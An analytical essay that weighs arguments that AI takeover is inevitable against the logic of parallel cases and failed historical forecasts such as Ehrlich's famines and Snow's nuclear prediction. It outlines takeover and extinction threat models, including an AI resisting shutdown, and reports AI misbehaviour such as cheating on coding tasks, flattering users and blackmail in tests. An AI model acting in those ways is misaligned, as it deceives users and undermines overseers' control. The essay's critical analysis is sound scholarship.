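# Is AI Takeover Inevitable? How to Judge Long-Horizon Arguments That May Prove Too Much

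## What inevitability arguments say, and what it means to prove too much

An inevitability argument is an argument that some outcome is certain, or nearly certain, because of lasting structural causes such as competition or the nature of a technology. On this reasoning, particular events hardly matter, because if one route to the outcome is blocked, another will lead there. People have argued this way about artificial intelligence since the mid-twentieth century, usually concluding that machines will end up in control of the world or that humanity will die out. Critics often answer that such arguments prove too much, meaning that the same reasoning would also lead to conclusions everyone knows are false.

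### Three specimens

Alan Turing, the British mathematician who helped found computer science, made an early inevitability argument in 1951. In a talk for BBC radio, he asked his listeners to assume, for the sake of argument, that intelligent machines were possible, and to consider what would follow from building them. He thought the machines would soon surpass human abilities, because they would not die and could sharpen their wits by talking to each other. "At some stage therefore we should have to expect the machines to take control," he concluded, referring to Samuel Butler's satirical novel *Erewhon*. Scholars still disagree about how far he was joking. He didn't say who would build the machines or what sequence of events would lead to their taking control. He gave no date either, though in another broadcast that year he said that if machines ever surpassed us, it would almost certainly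 be within the next thousand years.

*Capitalism as the Catalyst for AGI-Induced Human Extinction*, a later essay by the pseudonymous A. Nobody, proposes a mechanism. It starts from competition to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), a machine that can reason at human level in every domain. The essay argues that a company that keeps its safety limits loses to one that drops them, a government that slows down gives its rival the advantage, and a worldwide ban fails because states would carry on in secret. Sooner or later some system becomes able to rewrite its own goals, and it resists being switched off because a machine that is off cannot finish any task. The essay concludes that the only open question is when extinction will happen. When a reader objected that the argument showed only that extinction could happen, A. Nobody replied that, given enough time, "could" collapses into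 "will", and compared the situation to a skyscraper on sand, which an observer can know will fall without knowing the wind speed or the day.

The most guarded wording comes from *The Problem* (2024), by the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that studies the dangers of advanced AI. MIRI writes that if researchers build superintelligent AI, meaning AI far better than humans at everything, including science, business and war, with anything like present understanding or methods, "the expected outcome is human extinction". It argues that AI progress will not stop at the human level, that a superintelligence would very probably pursue goals, that those goals would very probably be the wrong ones, and that a superintelligence with the wrong goals would be lethal. But MIRI also holds that a sufficiently aggressive policy response can avert the catastrophe. It claims only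 that extinction is the expected outcome if people build such an AI, whereas A. Nobody adds that they will build it. A permanent worldwide halt would therefore refute A. Nobody's claim but not MIRI's.

None of the three arguments depends on a detailed account of how a takeover would happen. Their defenders don't see this as a weakness, because an outcome can be easier to predict than the path to it.

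### Misalignment and takeover

Misaligned AI is an AI system that pursues goals its developers and users did not intend. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (Grey and Segerie, 2025) distinguishes misalignment from misuse and systemic risks. In misuse, a person uses a working system to do harm. In systemic risks, harm comes from the way AI spreads through an economy or political order, and can occur even if no single system misbehaves. A system can be misaligned without being malicious or broken, because it may follow its instructions literally and still defeat their purpose.

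AI takeover means that AI systems gain lasting control over humanity's future against human wishes. Extinction is one form of it. In another, people survive but never again decide anything important. Grey and Segerie class this permanent disempowerment as an existential catastrophe too, because humanity could not recover from it. An AI system can be misaligned without taking over, as when a chatbot learns to flatter its users although its makers wanted honesty. So an argument that misalignment is certain to occur somewhere does not show that takeover is certain. It must also establish what the misaligned systems could do and whether anyone would stop them.

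### The charge of proving too much

Scott Alexander gave the charge a popular modern statement in *Proving Too Much* (2013), an essay on his blog Slate Star Codex. In his example, someone argues that you cannot be an atheist because it is impossible to disprove the existence of God. By the same reasoning, you cannot disbelieve in Bigfoot, since nobody can disprove Bigfoot either. If the conclusion about Bigfoot is absurd, something is wrong with the reasoning. Alexander's opening sentence confused the fault with the method of exposing it, as he conceded when readers complained. An argument that proves too much is faulty, and using a parallel case to show this is sound logic.

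The best-known parallel case is more than nine hundred years old. In 1078 Anselm of Canterbury, in a work called the *Proslogion*, tried to prove that God exists from the idea of God alone. He aimed the proof at "the fool" of the Psalms, who says that there is no God. Simplified a little from the reconstruction that the philosopher Graham Oppy gives in *Ontological Arguments*, it goes like this:

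1. God is the greatest conceivable being, one so great that nobody can conceive of a greater. Even the fool understands these words when he hears them.
2. Whatever a person understands exists in that person's understanding. So the greatest conceivable being exists at least there.
3. Suppose that it exists only there. We can still conceive of it existing in reality as well, and existing in reality is greater than existing in the understanding alone.
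4. In that case we can conceive of something greater than the greatest conceivable being, which is a contradiction.
5. So the supposition was false, and the greatest conceivable being exists in reality.

Gaunilo, a monk of Marmoutier, wrote a reply on the fool's behalf, which appears with Anselm's answer in Gaunilo and Anselm's *In Behalf of the Fool*. He asks the reader to imagine being told of a lost island, richer and more delightful than any other land. The description is easy to understand. But the speaker then says that you can no longer doubt the island exists, because it is in your understanding, and if it were not also in reality, any real land would be better than it. Gaunilo said he would not know who was the greater fool, himself if he accepted this proof or the other man if he thought he had given one.

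The modern form of the parallel replaces "being" with "island" throughout the five steps. Everyone understands the phrase "the greatest conceivable island", so the island exists in the understanding. If it existed only there, we could conceive of a greater island, namely a real one. The island must therefore be real. Alexander remarks that the same argument would let us bring jelly donuts into existence whenever we wanted.

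Speaks (2005), in *Gaunilo's reply to Anselm*, lays out the argument in three steps. If Anselm's proof were sound, we could give a sound proof that the island exists. We cannot give a sound proof that the island exists. Therefore Anselm's proof is not sound. The argument is valid and its second premise is hard to dispute, so its success depends on the first premise, which links the soundness of the two proofs. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Ontological Arguments*, the parallel must have the same logical form as the original, and its premises must be no less acceptable to the critic who offers it than the matching premises of the original.

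If Gaunilo's parallel meets these conditions, we know that Anselm's proof goes wrong somewhere, but not where. Philosophers who agree that the proof fails still disagree about why. Kant thought that existence is not a property a thing can have or lack. Others deny that existing makes a thing any greater, or say that the proof assumes what it sets out to establish. Bertrand Russell observed that it is much easier to feel sure that such arguments are no good than to say exactly what is wrong with them. This is also why the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy treats the parallel as a second-best option. A critic who can point to a false premise or an invalid step should do that. The parallel is useful when the original's terms are too vague for anyone to say which step to attack, as is often the case with arguments about "intelligence", "goals" and "control".

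Gaunilo's island counts against Anselm's argument, but it does not show that God does not exist. Gaunilo was a monk who warmly praised the rest of Anselm's book, and Anselm remarked that he was answering a Catholic who spoke for the fool. A Slate Star Codex reader explained the point using a distinction from the book *Good and Real* between invalidating an argument, which removes it as a reason for its conclusion, and countering it, which means giving a separate argument for the opposite conclusion. Gaunilo only invalidated Anselm's argument. Similarly, if a parallel invalidates an argument for AI takeover, the chance of takeover still depends on the remaining evidence.

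### Two ways to answer a parallel

A defender can look for a relevant difference, a feature that makes the reasoning work in the original case but fail in the parallel. Anselm's defenders usually cite one from the American philosopher Alvin Plantinga. He argued that any island could be bettered by one with more palm trees or coconuts, so the greatest possible island makes no more sense than the greatest possible number. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Anselm* explains that God's attributes, by contrast, have maximums. Maximum knowledge is knowing every truth, and maximum power is being able to do everything possible. The entry borrows the philosopher C. D. Broad's illustration that no proper fraction can exceed 1/1, whereas length, temperature and pain have no upper limit.

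Critics have challenged this attractive reply in several ways. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out that more palm trees do not always improve an island, because past some number they crowd it. And since the good things about islands compete for space, nobody can know in advance that there is no best mixture. Brian Garrett argued in 2013 that a perfect island has the ideal size, number of coconuts and sea temperature. Danielyan, in *On behalf of St Anselm*, answered that "ideal size" means nothing until somebody says what the island is for, and that an island ideal for a given number of inhabitants is too small for one more, and so on without end.

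There may well be no greatest possible island, but that may not help Anselm. A difference between two cases is relevant only if it makes some premise true in one and false in the other. Anselm's first two steps require only that the fool understand the words, and people do understand descriptions of impossible things. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy itself grants that we understand the idea of a largest natural number well enough to see that there isn't one. If understanding the words is enough, the impossible island exists in the understanding along with God. Oppy adds in *Ontological Arguments* that the fool thinks both are impossible to begin with, and that nothing in Anselm's proof gives him a reason to treat them differently.

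A. Nobody's essay on competition preemptively gives the same type of reply to an obvious comparison for a race to build AGI: the nuclear arms race, which governments have restrained to some extent. A. Nobody writes that nuclear weapons need special materials and large facilities, while AGI needs only computing power, which small groups will eventually have. This difference is relevant because it bears directly on the premise that the race can't be stopped, but whether it is real is a factual question.

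The defender's other option is to accept the second conclusion. The essay *One Man's Modus Ponens* discusses the philosophers' saying for this, that one man's modus ponens is another man's modus tollens. Modus ponens argues forward from premises to a conclusion, while modus tollens argues back from a false conclusion to a false premise. If an argument is valid, you can't consistently accept its premises and reject its conclusion, but you can choose whether to accept the conclusion or reject a premise. One commenter on Alexander's essay offered, as an obvious absurdity, the idea that a very rich man's power to exploit a destitute woman would count against private property. The parallel didn't persuade a Marxist reader, who already believed its conclusion and answered that communists had been saying so for a couple of centuries.

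For this reason, a parallel argument works best when the historical record shows that its conclusion is false. A defender of the original argument can always accept an odd view about property, but it is much harder to accept that a famine, war or collapse happened when it did not.

### How a bad parallel misleads

Anselm fairly objected that Gaunilo had changed his wording. Gaunilo described a thing greater than all others, but Anselm had argued from a being than which nobody can conceive a greater, and the contradiction in step 4 depends on that phrase. If a thing merely surpasses everything else that exists, somebody may still conceive of a greater one, and no contradiction follows without an extra premise. Gaunilo's island, as he first described it, is therefore not quite a parallel to Anselm's God. Later writers met the objection by rewording the description, and the Internet Encyclopedia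 of Philosophy even inserts the stronger phrase, in brackets, into its quotation from Gaunilo. But a critic who changes one phrase of an argument may be refuting something its author never said, and the change is easy to miss when the two versions sound alike.

Two examples from the discussion under Alexander's essay show subtler problems. In the first, someone says that slavery is wrong because some masters beat their slaves, and is told that marriage must then be wrong too, because some husbands beat their wives. The reply correctly shows that the stated reason is inadequate, but it doesn't defend slavery, because the critic can easily add that slaves had no way to leave. In the second, a father warns his daughter that her boyfriend is a bad influence because he is a criminal, and she replies that Martin Luther King was a criminal too. Her reply refutes the claim that all criminals are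 bad influences. If the father meant that criminals are bad influences more often than other people, King is one exception and the warning keeps most of its force. Arguments about AI often shift between these stronger and weaker kinds of claim. A single sound parallel is enough to refute "this is certain to happen", but it weakens "this will probably happen" much less.

The method's speed is also a practical hazard. Alexander liked how fast it was, and says he disposed of one anti-abortion argument in five seconds. A commenter who distrusted the method pointed out that the honest answer to a parallel is often a fine distinction that takes several minutes to explain, and that an audience will hear it as an excuse. The quick objection can therefore win even when the cases don't match.

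Arguments about AI have to be compared with historical cases, which never match in form as closely as Anselm's and Gaunilo's arguments do, so the work needs a fixed order. The first step is to establish which outcome the argument claims, on what condition and by when. The second is to examine earlier forecasts that people made with similar confidence on similar grounds, including those that came true, and to draw five tests from them, one of which is the parallel case. The third is to apply those tests to the main arguments for AI takeover, and the last is to turn whatever survives into a probability.

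## Fixing the claim: which outcome, on what condition, by when

The claim "AI takeover is inevitable" is too vague to judge. It doesn't specify how bad the outcome would be, whether something else has to happen first, or when the takeover would happen. Without these details, a version of the claim that is almost certainly true can make one that is far from certain seem plausible.

### Three outcomes

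The least demanding outcome is that some AI system is misaligned at some time, and this has already happened. Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, both of MIRI, collect examples in an online appendix to *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025), their book arguing that superintelligent AI would kill everyone. Among chatbots, Claude 3.7 Sonnet regularly cheated on coding tasks, ChatGPT began flattering its users to an extreme degree after an update, and Grok called itself "MechaHitler". Barnett, Erdil and Besiroglu (2025) reprint the list to attack it in *Unfalsifiable stories of doom*, an essay for the AI company Mechanize, but they accept that such behaviour occurs and is generally harmful. Developers keep releasing new systems, any of which could go wrong, so a forecast that some system would be misaligned was always very likely to come true.

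The claim that a very powerful AI will be misaligned is much larger. For it to come true, somebody must build such a system, and developers' methods for finding and correcting faults must then fail on it. Yudkowsky and Soares expect them to fail because of a gap between "before", when an AI is too weak to kill everyone or resist correction, and "after", when any attempt to kill everyone would succeed. Engineers can test their ideas only before the gap, but the ideas have to work after it, on the first try.

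Barnett and colleagues doubt that the gap is so sharp. They point out that Microsoft is hard to shut down but can't conquer the world, and they expect AI systems to spend time in the same middle range, where people can watch them fail and fix them. They say OpenAI made its models far more controllable this way between GPT-1 and GPT-5. A gradual rise in ability would give people more chances to learn. It would help less if a system strong enough to be dangerous failed in ways that weaker systems never had, or if it could hide its faults until it was too late to fix them.

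For a takeover, a misaligned AI also needs aims that controlling people would serve, enough power to beat everyone who resists (other AI systems included), and the ability to stay in control. *Is It Cringe To Believe AI Will Kill Us All?*, a review of the book, separates these points well. The reviewer agrees that artificial minds will eventually far exceed human ones and that a superintelligence could defeat humanity, but is less persuaded that it would certainly decide to, or that it would fail to serve its creators. The reviewer still opposes building one, whether the chance of disaster is 10% or 90%. That may be the right policy, but the difference between 10% and 90% matters a great deal to whether takeover is inevitable.

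### Conditional claims and prophecies

The book, like MIRI's *The Problem*, makes a conditional claim. Yudkowsky and Soares predict that everyone will die if any group builds superintelligence with "anything remotely like current techniques" and present understanding (quoted in *Book Review If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*). They also say that humanity should build superintelligence someday (*Why don't you care about the values of any entities other than humans?*, on the book's website). So people could avoid the predicted outcome by not building superintelligence, or by first learning to build it differently.

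Yudkowsky has sounded less conditional elsewhere. Kraus (2025), in *The Case for AI Doom Rests on Three Unsettled Questions*, recalls his post of April 1, 2022, ostensibly an April Fool's joke, that announced "death with dignity" as MIRI's new strategy. He wrote that humanity would obviously not solve the alignment problem, which is how to get an AI to want what its makers intend. That is a forecast about human conduct, and it rules out one of the two ways to avoid the outcome.

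A person can be nearly certain of a conditional claim and still think the outcome is only about as likely as not, because the condition may not be met. Suppose, for illustration, that someone puts the chance of extinction at 95% if anyone builds superintelligence by present methods this century, and the chance that anyone does so at 50%. The chance of extinction by this route is then 0.95 × 0.5, or 47.5%.

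The philosopher Karl Popper made a similar distinction when he attacked historicism, the belief that history follows laws that let us foretell its course. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Karl Popper* explains, he held that scientific predictions usually have the form "If X takes place, then Y will take place", whereas a prophecy has the form "Y will take place". Astronomers make successful prophecies, such as those of eclipses, by combining conditional laws with evidence that the conditions hold. But Popper thought this could work over the long term only for systems that are "well isolated, stationary, and recurrent". The solar system comes close, since empty space protects it from outside disturbance and its motions repeat, but human society does not. He also accused historicists of mistaking trends for universal laws, when a trend can stop if the conditions behind it change.

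Popper also argued that the growth of knowledge strongly influences history, and that nobody can know today what people will discover tomorrow. Nobody can therefore predict the course of history to the extent that it depends on discoveries. *Why longtermism isn't an idea that could save one hundred billion trillion lives* quotes this argument in full. But Popper expressly accepted that social scientists can predict that certain developments will follow under certain conditions.

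By this standard, A. Nobody's essay on competition contains a prophecy, while Yudkowsky and Soares make a conditional prediction. Their prediction also avoids the argument about knowledge because it is conditional on the present state of understanding, but this means it applies to less and less of the future as understanding improves.

Popper's arguments don't justify dismissing every forecast about AI. Max Daniel, a researcher at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, objected that climatologists make useful long-range forecasts even though the climate depends partly on what people do, and that forecasts about AI are harder only in degree. The essay on longtermism answers that climate models rest on physical laws, whereas forecasts of superintelligence extend trends such as Moore's law, the regular doubling of the number of transistors on a chip. Relying on trends is a weakness in any forecast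 that gives a date, but it doesn't make everything about the future of AI unpredictable. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy also reports an objection from the philosopher Hudelson that Popper never showed there could be no laws of social development. Popper's argument about knowledge applies to optimists too, because if nobody can predict discoveries, nobody can promise that researchers will discover how to align a superintelligence in time.

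### Within how many years?

A forecast without a deadline is very hard to get wrong. *On Inevitability* (Borretti, 2026) points out that the word "inevitable" covers the entire future of humanity, and that almost anything will happen over so long a time. Human extinction is inevitable in this sense, if only because of thermodynamics. The problem comes when someone uses a claim about the distant future to justify a conclusion about the present. Humans may well not be the dominant intelligence in a million years, but that is no reason to build superintelligence now, just as knowing that you will die someday is no reason to die today. Borretti suggests replacing "inevitable" with "n-inevitable", where n is a number of years.

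The claim that superintelligence is 10-inevitable would be proved false if ten years passed and nobody had built it. Borretti thinks it is already false, because in effect only two companies work at the frontier, both in the same city. They must spend hundreds of billions of dollars to push the frontier slightly forward, and they have little political power to oppose regulation. It would have been easier to call the spread of nuclear weapons inevitable when Indonesia, Sweden and Switzerland all wanted them.

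These facts are good evidence that governments could stop the work, but not that they will. A forecast can be very likely to come true even though a few determined people could make it fail. The facts also become weaker evidence against inevitability as n grows. At ten years, the small number of companies is a serious obstacle to any claim of inevitability. At a hundred years, that obstacle may be gone, and A. Nobody predicts that small groups will eventually have enough computing power to build AGI.

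Yudkowsky and Soares decline to name a year. In *When is this worrisome sort of AI going to be developed?*, on the book's website, they recall that the physicist Leo Szilard warned the United States about nuclear weapons in 1939 but could not have said that the first bomb would be ready to test in six years. They also cite the forecasting site Metaculus, where the estimated arrival of the first truly general AI moved from 2049 to 2037 to 2033 between 2021 and 2023. This is a fair defence, and the missing date does little to weaken a conditional claim about what happens once somebody builds the machine. But it seriously weakens A. Nobody's claim, because extinction "sooner or later" is compatible with any number of years of human survival.

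Setting out the outcome, the condition and the horizon makes the differences plain:

| Claim | Outcome | Condition | Horizon |
|---|---|---|---|
| Turing (1951) | Machines take control | Intelligent machines are possible and people build them | None for the loss of control |
| A. Nobody | AI drives humanity extinct | None | None |
| Yudkowsky and Soares (2025) | Everyone dies | Somebody builds superintelligence with roughly present methods and understanding | Starts when somebody builds it |
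| The claim Borretti rejects | Superintelligence exists | None | Ten years |

Even a small yearly risk can add up to a large one over many years if it doesn't shrink too fast. But anyone who defends an undated claim this way needs to give a probability for each horizon.

### Easy calls and hard calls

Yudkowsky and Soares have a serious reason for being confident about the outcome while declining to predict how it will come about. They divide forecasts into easy calls and hard calls, and think competent forecasting means telling them apart. You can be very sure that your lottery ticket won't win, though nobody can predict which numbers you will choose or which will be drawn. An ice cube left in hot water for ten minutes will melt, though nobody can calculate where each of its molecules will be. In such cases, they write, "we know where almost all paths lead". They make the same point about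 the chess program Stockfish, which will beat you even though you can't foresee its moves.

This is why their book can include a detailed story of an AI takeover that they don't expect to come true. *Resources for Part II*, also on the website, explains that each choice in such a story may be plausible, but a few choices are enough to make the whole story improbable. If a story has twenty steps, and each has an 80% chance given the ones before it, the whole story has a 0.8^20 chance, or about 1%. But the chance of the ending is the sum of the chances of all the stories that end that way, so it can be close to 100% even if the chance of each story is close to 0%. A critic who finds a hole in one story therefore removes only that story's share of the total.

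The reasoning is sound, and it answers people who reject the danger merely because nobody can say how a takeover would happen. But it works only if nearly all the ways events could unfold lead to the same outcome. We know this about ice, lotteries and chess for specific reasons.

An ice cube contains roughly 10²⁴ molecules, which move almost independently, so their individual variations cancel out. The random variation in the average of N independent parts typically shrinks in proportion to 1/√N. With a hundred parts it is a tenth of what it would be with one, and with 10²⁴ parts it is a trillionth. The second law of thermodynamics, which has been thoroughly tested, also determines which way the heat will flow. And nothing in the glass is trying to keep the ice frozen, whereas a person who wanted to save it could lift it out with a spoon.

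With a lottery we rely on counting. Six numbers drawn from 49 can form 13,983,816 combinations, and the machine makes them equally likely. We are confident about Stockfish because of its record and because a much stronger player is trying to win under fixed rules.

The development of AI has little in common with the ice cube, which has countless independent parts. On Borretti's account, AI has two leading companies that share people, ideas and methods. They are likely to make the same mistakes, and one government's decision could affect them both. There is also no tested law for predicting what a superintelligence would want. Yudkowsky and Soares rely partly on a comparison between AI training and evolution. An argument that counts possible goals like lottery outcomes would need evidence that training picks goals as blindly as a lottery machine picks numbers. People, including Yudkowsky and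 Soares, are also trying to prevent the outcome. *Is It Cringe To Believe AI Will Kill Us All?* quotes a passage from their book in which they point out that people who expected nuclear war to destroy everything within decades were right about the danger but wrong about humanity's ability to decide not to die.

Chess is a better comparison, though only for the last stage. If a superintelligence existed and was set on defeating humanity, we could predict fairly easily that it would win, however hard people resisted. But a chess program plays because its makers set it to play. The comparison gives no reason to think that anyone will build a superintelligence, or that it would want a contest with humanity.

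One of the authors' "easy calls" could turn their conditional claim into an unconditional prediction of extinction. They hold that if the laws of physics seem to permit something, someone will eventually do it. Superintelligence seems physically possible, so someone will eventually build it. This call is easy mainly because it has no deadline. The authors can accept it without predicting extinction, because people may learn to build superintelligence safely before anyone builds it.

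Even friendly readers prefer a less certain claim than the comparison with physics suggests. *Book Review If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* accepts the thesis but inserts "probably" before "dies". Yudkowsky and Soares mention Vesna Vulović, who survived a plane crash in 1972, as a hopeful example of an easy call that turned out wrong.

### Can anyone test the claim in advance?

Barnett and colleagues call the case for doom "functionally unfalsifiable", which they consider a worse fault than overconfidence. They ask that a theory about how training shapes an AI's motives yield predictions about earlier systems, but not that Yudkowsky and Soares produce a hostile superintelligence as evidence. Millions of people use AI every day, in situations its training never covered, and they rarely if ever catch it plotting to kill everyone. Yudkowsky and Soares reply that friendly behaviour is weak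 evidence about motives, because companies train their models to appear friendly. Barnett and colleagues compare this to suspecting that a coworker who brings in homemade cookies means to poison the office. Bringing cookies is compatible with many motives, but the poisoning theory isn't credible without specific evidence.

S.K., in *Mechanize Work's essay on Unfalsifiable Doom*, answers that no known model could take over or even survive without people, so a hostile one would gain nothing by trying. If that is right, both sides should expect today's models not to rebel, and the fact that they don't is weak evidence for either side. But Yudkowsky and Soares also count misbehaviour, such as blackmail in a test, as support for their theory. By the rules of probability, if seeing blackmail in a test makes the theory more likely, not seeing it must make the theory less likely, though perhaps only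 slightly.

Present systems provide some evidence, and the dispute is over how to interpret it. Barnett and colleagues say that the listed misbehaviour looks human and that this counts against the theory that training produces alien motives. S.K. points to GPT-4o, which developed a persona obsessed with spirals, and adds that human motives would be little comfort anyway, since humans have committed genocide.

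Defenders of the book's forecast also argue that if it is untestable, so is the optimistic alternative. Suppose two people both expect AI to become steadily more capable and independent, but one thinks everyone will then die and the other thinks everyone will be fine. They expect the same observations until the end, so nothing that happens before then can favour either forecast.

This shows that the optimist doesn't win by default. But it applies only if the two forecasts agree about everything before the end, and someone who understands a process well enough to be certain of its end can usually predict something distinctive about its middle. An astronomer who forecasts an asteroid impact can also say where to look for the asteroid next month. The two sides aren't symmetric when their claims are undated, either. Events could refute "AI will never take over" as early as tomorrow, but they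 can never refute "AI will take over eventually". If both claims have a deadline of n years, events could refute either one.

Scientists don't always give up a theory when a prediction fails. The philosopher Imre Lakatos made this point against Popper, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy. He argued that if astronomers had not found Neptune where Newton's physics implied it should be, they would have blamed the atmosphere or an asteroid belt and kept the physics. In his view, scientists abandon a theory only when the research around it gradually stops making progress. Yudkowsky and Soares are therefore entitled to revise their views in light of language models. Barnett and colleagues make the more damaging complaint that the two have only explained such evidence afterwards, without making clear predictions beforehand.

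A forum post, *The unfalsifiable belief in doomsday superintelligence*, raises a related worry about arguments that list many routes to extinction: whenever a critic rules out one route, defenders offer another. An argument can reasonably list many routes, since many different stories can share an ending. But ruling one out should lower the total probability at least a little. If a defender's confidence stays the same whichever routes are ruled out, it must rest on something other than those routes.

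A forecast that nobody can test in advance may still be true, so the objection that it is unfalsifiable mainly concerns how confident anyone should be in it. *Thoughts on likelihood of existential risks by misaligned AI* shares Barnett and colleagues' standard for a testable theory but doesn't dismiss the danger. Pessimists disagree about why the result would be bad, with some expecting sudden extinction and others a loss of control over the future. The paper treats this disagreement as a reason to be wary of assigning high probabilities to doom.

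## Six confident structural forecasts: three that failed and three that held

Inevitability arguments predate worries about AI, and some are old enough that we know how they turned out. The six forecasts below, three that failed and three that held, all rest on a lasting mechanism, such as population growth or natural selection. Because they are famous cases with known results, they can show how such forecasts succeed or fail, but not how often. Measuring that would take scored samples of forecasts.

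### Population and food

In 1798 the English economist Thomas Malthus argued that the need for food would always hold humanity back. Time's *A State of Siege* (1968) quotes his central claim that population, "when unchecked, increases in a geometrical ratio", while food increases only in an arithmetical one.

A quantity grows geometrically if it multiplies by the same factor in each period, and arithmetically if it rises by the same amount. Malthus thought an unchecked population would double every 25 years, as he believed the American colonists had done. Suppose population and food both start at 1, and food rises by 1 every 25 years. Population would reach 512 and food 10 after 225 years, and 4,096 and 13 after 300 years. People need food to live, so population can never get that far ahead. Either people have fewer children, or hunger, disease and war kill more of them.

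Malthus gave no date for a catastrophe because he thought these checks were already at work. His account fit the past fairly well. In most farming societies before 1800, better harvests eventually led to more people rather than richer ones.

The American biologist Paul Ehrlich did give a date. In the prologue of *The Population Bomb* (1968), which opens with "The battle to feed all of humanity is over", he predicted that hundreds of millions of people would starve in the 1970s whatever emergency programmes anyone began. The British novelist and physicist C. P. Snow gave a similar warning in a lecture that year, saying that large-scale famine might come "perhaps in ten years", and Time reported that many demographers and agronomists agreed with Snow. He thought famine could be avoided if rich countries gave poor ones perhaps 20% of their national product for 15 years, poor countries grew food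 more efficiently, and people everywhere had fewer children. He doubted they would do it.

The forecasters were right about population but wrong about food. Time reported that demographers expected more than 6 billion people by the end of the century, and there were about 6.1 billion in 2000. The famines of the 1970s, in Bangladesh, Ethiopia, Cambodia and elsewhere, killed a few million people, roughly a hundredth of what Ehrlich expected. Government policy was the main cause of the century's deadliest famine, which killed tens of millions in China and had ended by 1962. Since the early 1960s, the world's average cereal yield has risen from about 1.4 tonnes per hectare to more than 4, and the food available per person has risen from about 2,200 calories a day to more than 2,900. The average number of children per woman has fallen from about 5 to about 2.2.

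Plant breeding accounts for much of the rise in yields. Traditional wheat grows tall, and a lot of fertiliser makes its ears so heavy that the plant falls over. In Mexico, the American agronomist Norman Borlaug and his colleagues bred short, stiff-stemmed varieties that could carry the extra grain. India imported 18,000 tonnes of this seed in 1966, and its wheat harvest rose from about 12 million tonnes in 1965 to about 20 million in 1970. Two years before Ehrlich published his forecast, farmers were already planting the wheat that would help prevent the famines he predicted. Addeke Boerma, who then ran the United Nations' food agency, told Time that high-yield cereals would keep the world from mass famine.

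The fall in fertility matters even more, because no single improvement in farming can keep up with geometrical growth forever. A population growing by 2% a year triples in about 55 years, and that growth would by now have used up nearly all the gain in yields. When Borlaug accepted the Nobel Peace Prize in 1970, he said the new crops had given humanity only a breathing space. In country after country, people chose to have smaller families as they grew richer, stayed in school longer and saw fewer of their children die, whereas Malthus had expected people with more food to raise more children.

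Charitable foundations and governments paid for much of the new wheat and rice, partly because they worried about hunger. Palladium's *The Lifecycle of an Apocalypse*, an essay on failed predictions of doom, makes this sound too automatic when it credits "the normal operation of industry" with solving the problem of scarcity. Worry about population also led to cruelty, including India's campaign of forced sterilisation in the mid-1970s. Ehrlich and Snow had identified a real danger, but Ehrlich was wrong to add that nothing anyone did could prevent the famines, because the work that would prevent them was well under way.

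### Nuclear explosions within ten years

Snow had made an even more confident forecast eight years earlier. In *The Moral Un-Neutrality of Science*, a speech he gave to American scientists in December 1960 and published in the journal *Science* the next month, he said, "Within, at the most, ten years, some of those bombs are going off." He called this a certainty and said he was speaking as responsibly as he could.

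His reasoning was statistical: if enough states made enough nuclear weapons, some would explode through accident, folly or madness, and it didn't matter which. He meant explosions other than weapons tests, which had been going on for years. The certainty applied if the powers failed to agree on restricting tests, the arms race sped up and other countries joined it, a condition that people who quote him usually leave out. He expected many countries to join. Goldstein and Miller's *Accidental War* reports his forecast that 12 countries would be able to make fissionable material by 1965.

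This certainty seems inconsistent with what he had said a few months before. In *Honorary Degree Assembly*, an address at Dartmouth College, Snow (1960) warned scientists not to exaggerate a danger, even for the best of reasons. He said they should give an upper and a lower limit and admit that "between the two we have to guess". He thought that departing from strict honesty to warn people would do more harm than good in the long run.

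By the end of 1970 no nuclear weapon had exploded outside a test, and none has since. Snow's statistical argument depended on the number of weapons, and the world's stockpile roughly doubled during the decade, from about 20,000 to nearly 40,000. China also tested its first bomb in 1964. A defender of Snow could reply that his condition was never met, because the United States, the Soviet Union and Britain agreed in 1963 to stop testing everywhere except underground. But the treaty did not reduce the number of weapons.

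There were several near misses. Four weeks after the speech, an American bomber broke up over North Carolina and dropped two nuclear bombs. Neither exploded, though by one account five of the six safety devices on one of them failed. In October 1962, during the Cuban missile crisis, American ships dropped small explosive charges to force a Soviet submarine to the surface. They did not know that it carried a nuclear torpedo. By some accounts the captain wanted to fire the torpedo and a fellow officer, Vasili Arkhipov, talked him out of it. American bombers carrying nuclear weapons crashed in Spain in 1966 and in Greenland in 1968. In both crashes the ordinary explosive inside some of the bombs went off and scattered plutonium, so in a sense Snow was right that some of the bombs would go off within ten years.

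Those accidents caused no nuclear blast because the ordinary explosive in a weapon has to squeeze the plutonium evenly from all sides at almost the same instant. In a crash it usually goes off at one point first, which squeezes the metal unevenly and blows it apart. Designers had worked to make sure that this kind of detonation would not cause a nuclear blast, and during the 1960s the United States also began fitting electronic locks to its weapons. In 1963 Washington and Moscow set up a direct communications link. Snow's argument left all this out. He was right that more weapons meant more chances for an accident, but he treated the danger from each weapon as though nobody could reduce it.

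Historians and political scientists still argue about how much of the result was luck. Rendall (2022), in *Nuclear war as a predictable surprise*, credits it partly to skill and partly to luck, and compares it to a safe flight, after which passengers thank the pilot and forget that planes sometimes crash. President Kennedy reportedly put the chance of war during the Cuban crisis at between one in three and even. A writer in the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists (2012) said he would not have accepted even a one-in-six chance of such a disaster to avoid a certain Soviet invasion of Western Europe. Mueller (2010), in *Atomic Obsession*, by contrast, uses Snow's "certainty" as an early example of decades of needless alarm, and argues that the great powers would have avoided a third world war even if nobody had invented the bomb. His argument is reasonable for deliberate war, but much less reassuring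 about a war started by a bomber breaking up in mid-air or a frightened submarine crew.

Even on the gloomier view, though, Snow was overconfident and not just unlucky, since a disaster with a one-in-three chance probably won't happen. Rendall thinks the yearly risk of nuclear war is closer to one in a hundred than one in a million. A yearly risk of one in a hundred gives a chance of about 10% over ten years, whereas Snow would have needed a yearly risk of about 26% to be even 95% sure. He was predicting any explosion, which is more likely than a war, so his chance of being right was higher than 10%. His fear and his demand for arms control were reasonable, but nothing known then or since justifies even near-certainty.

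### The collapse of capitalism

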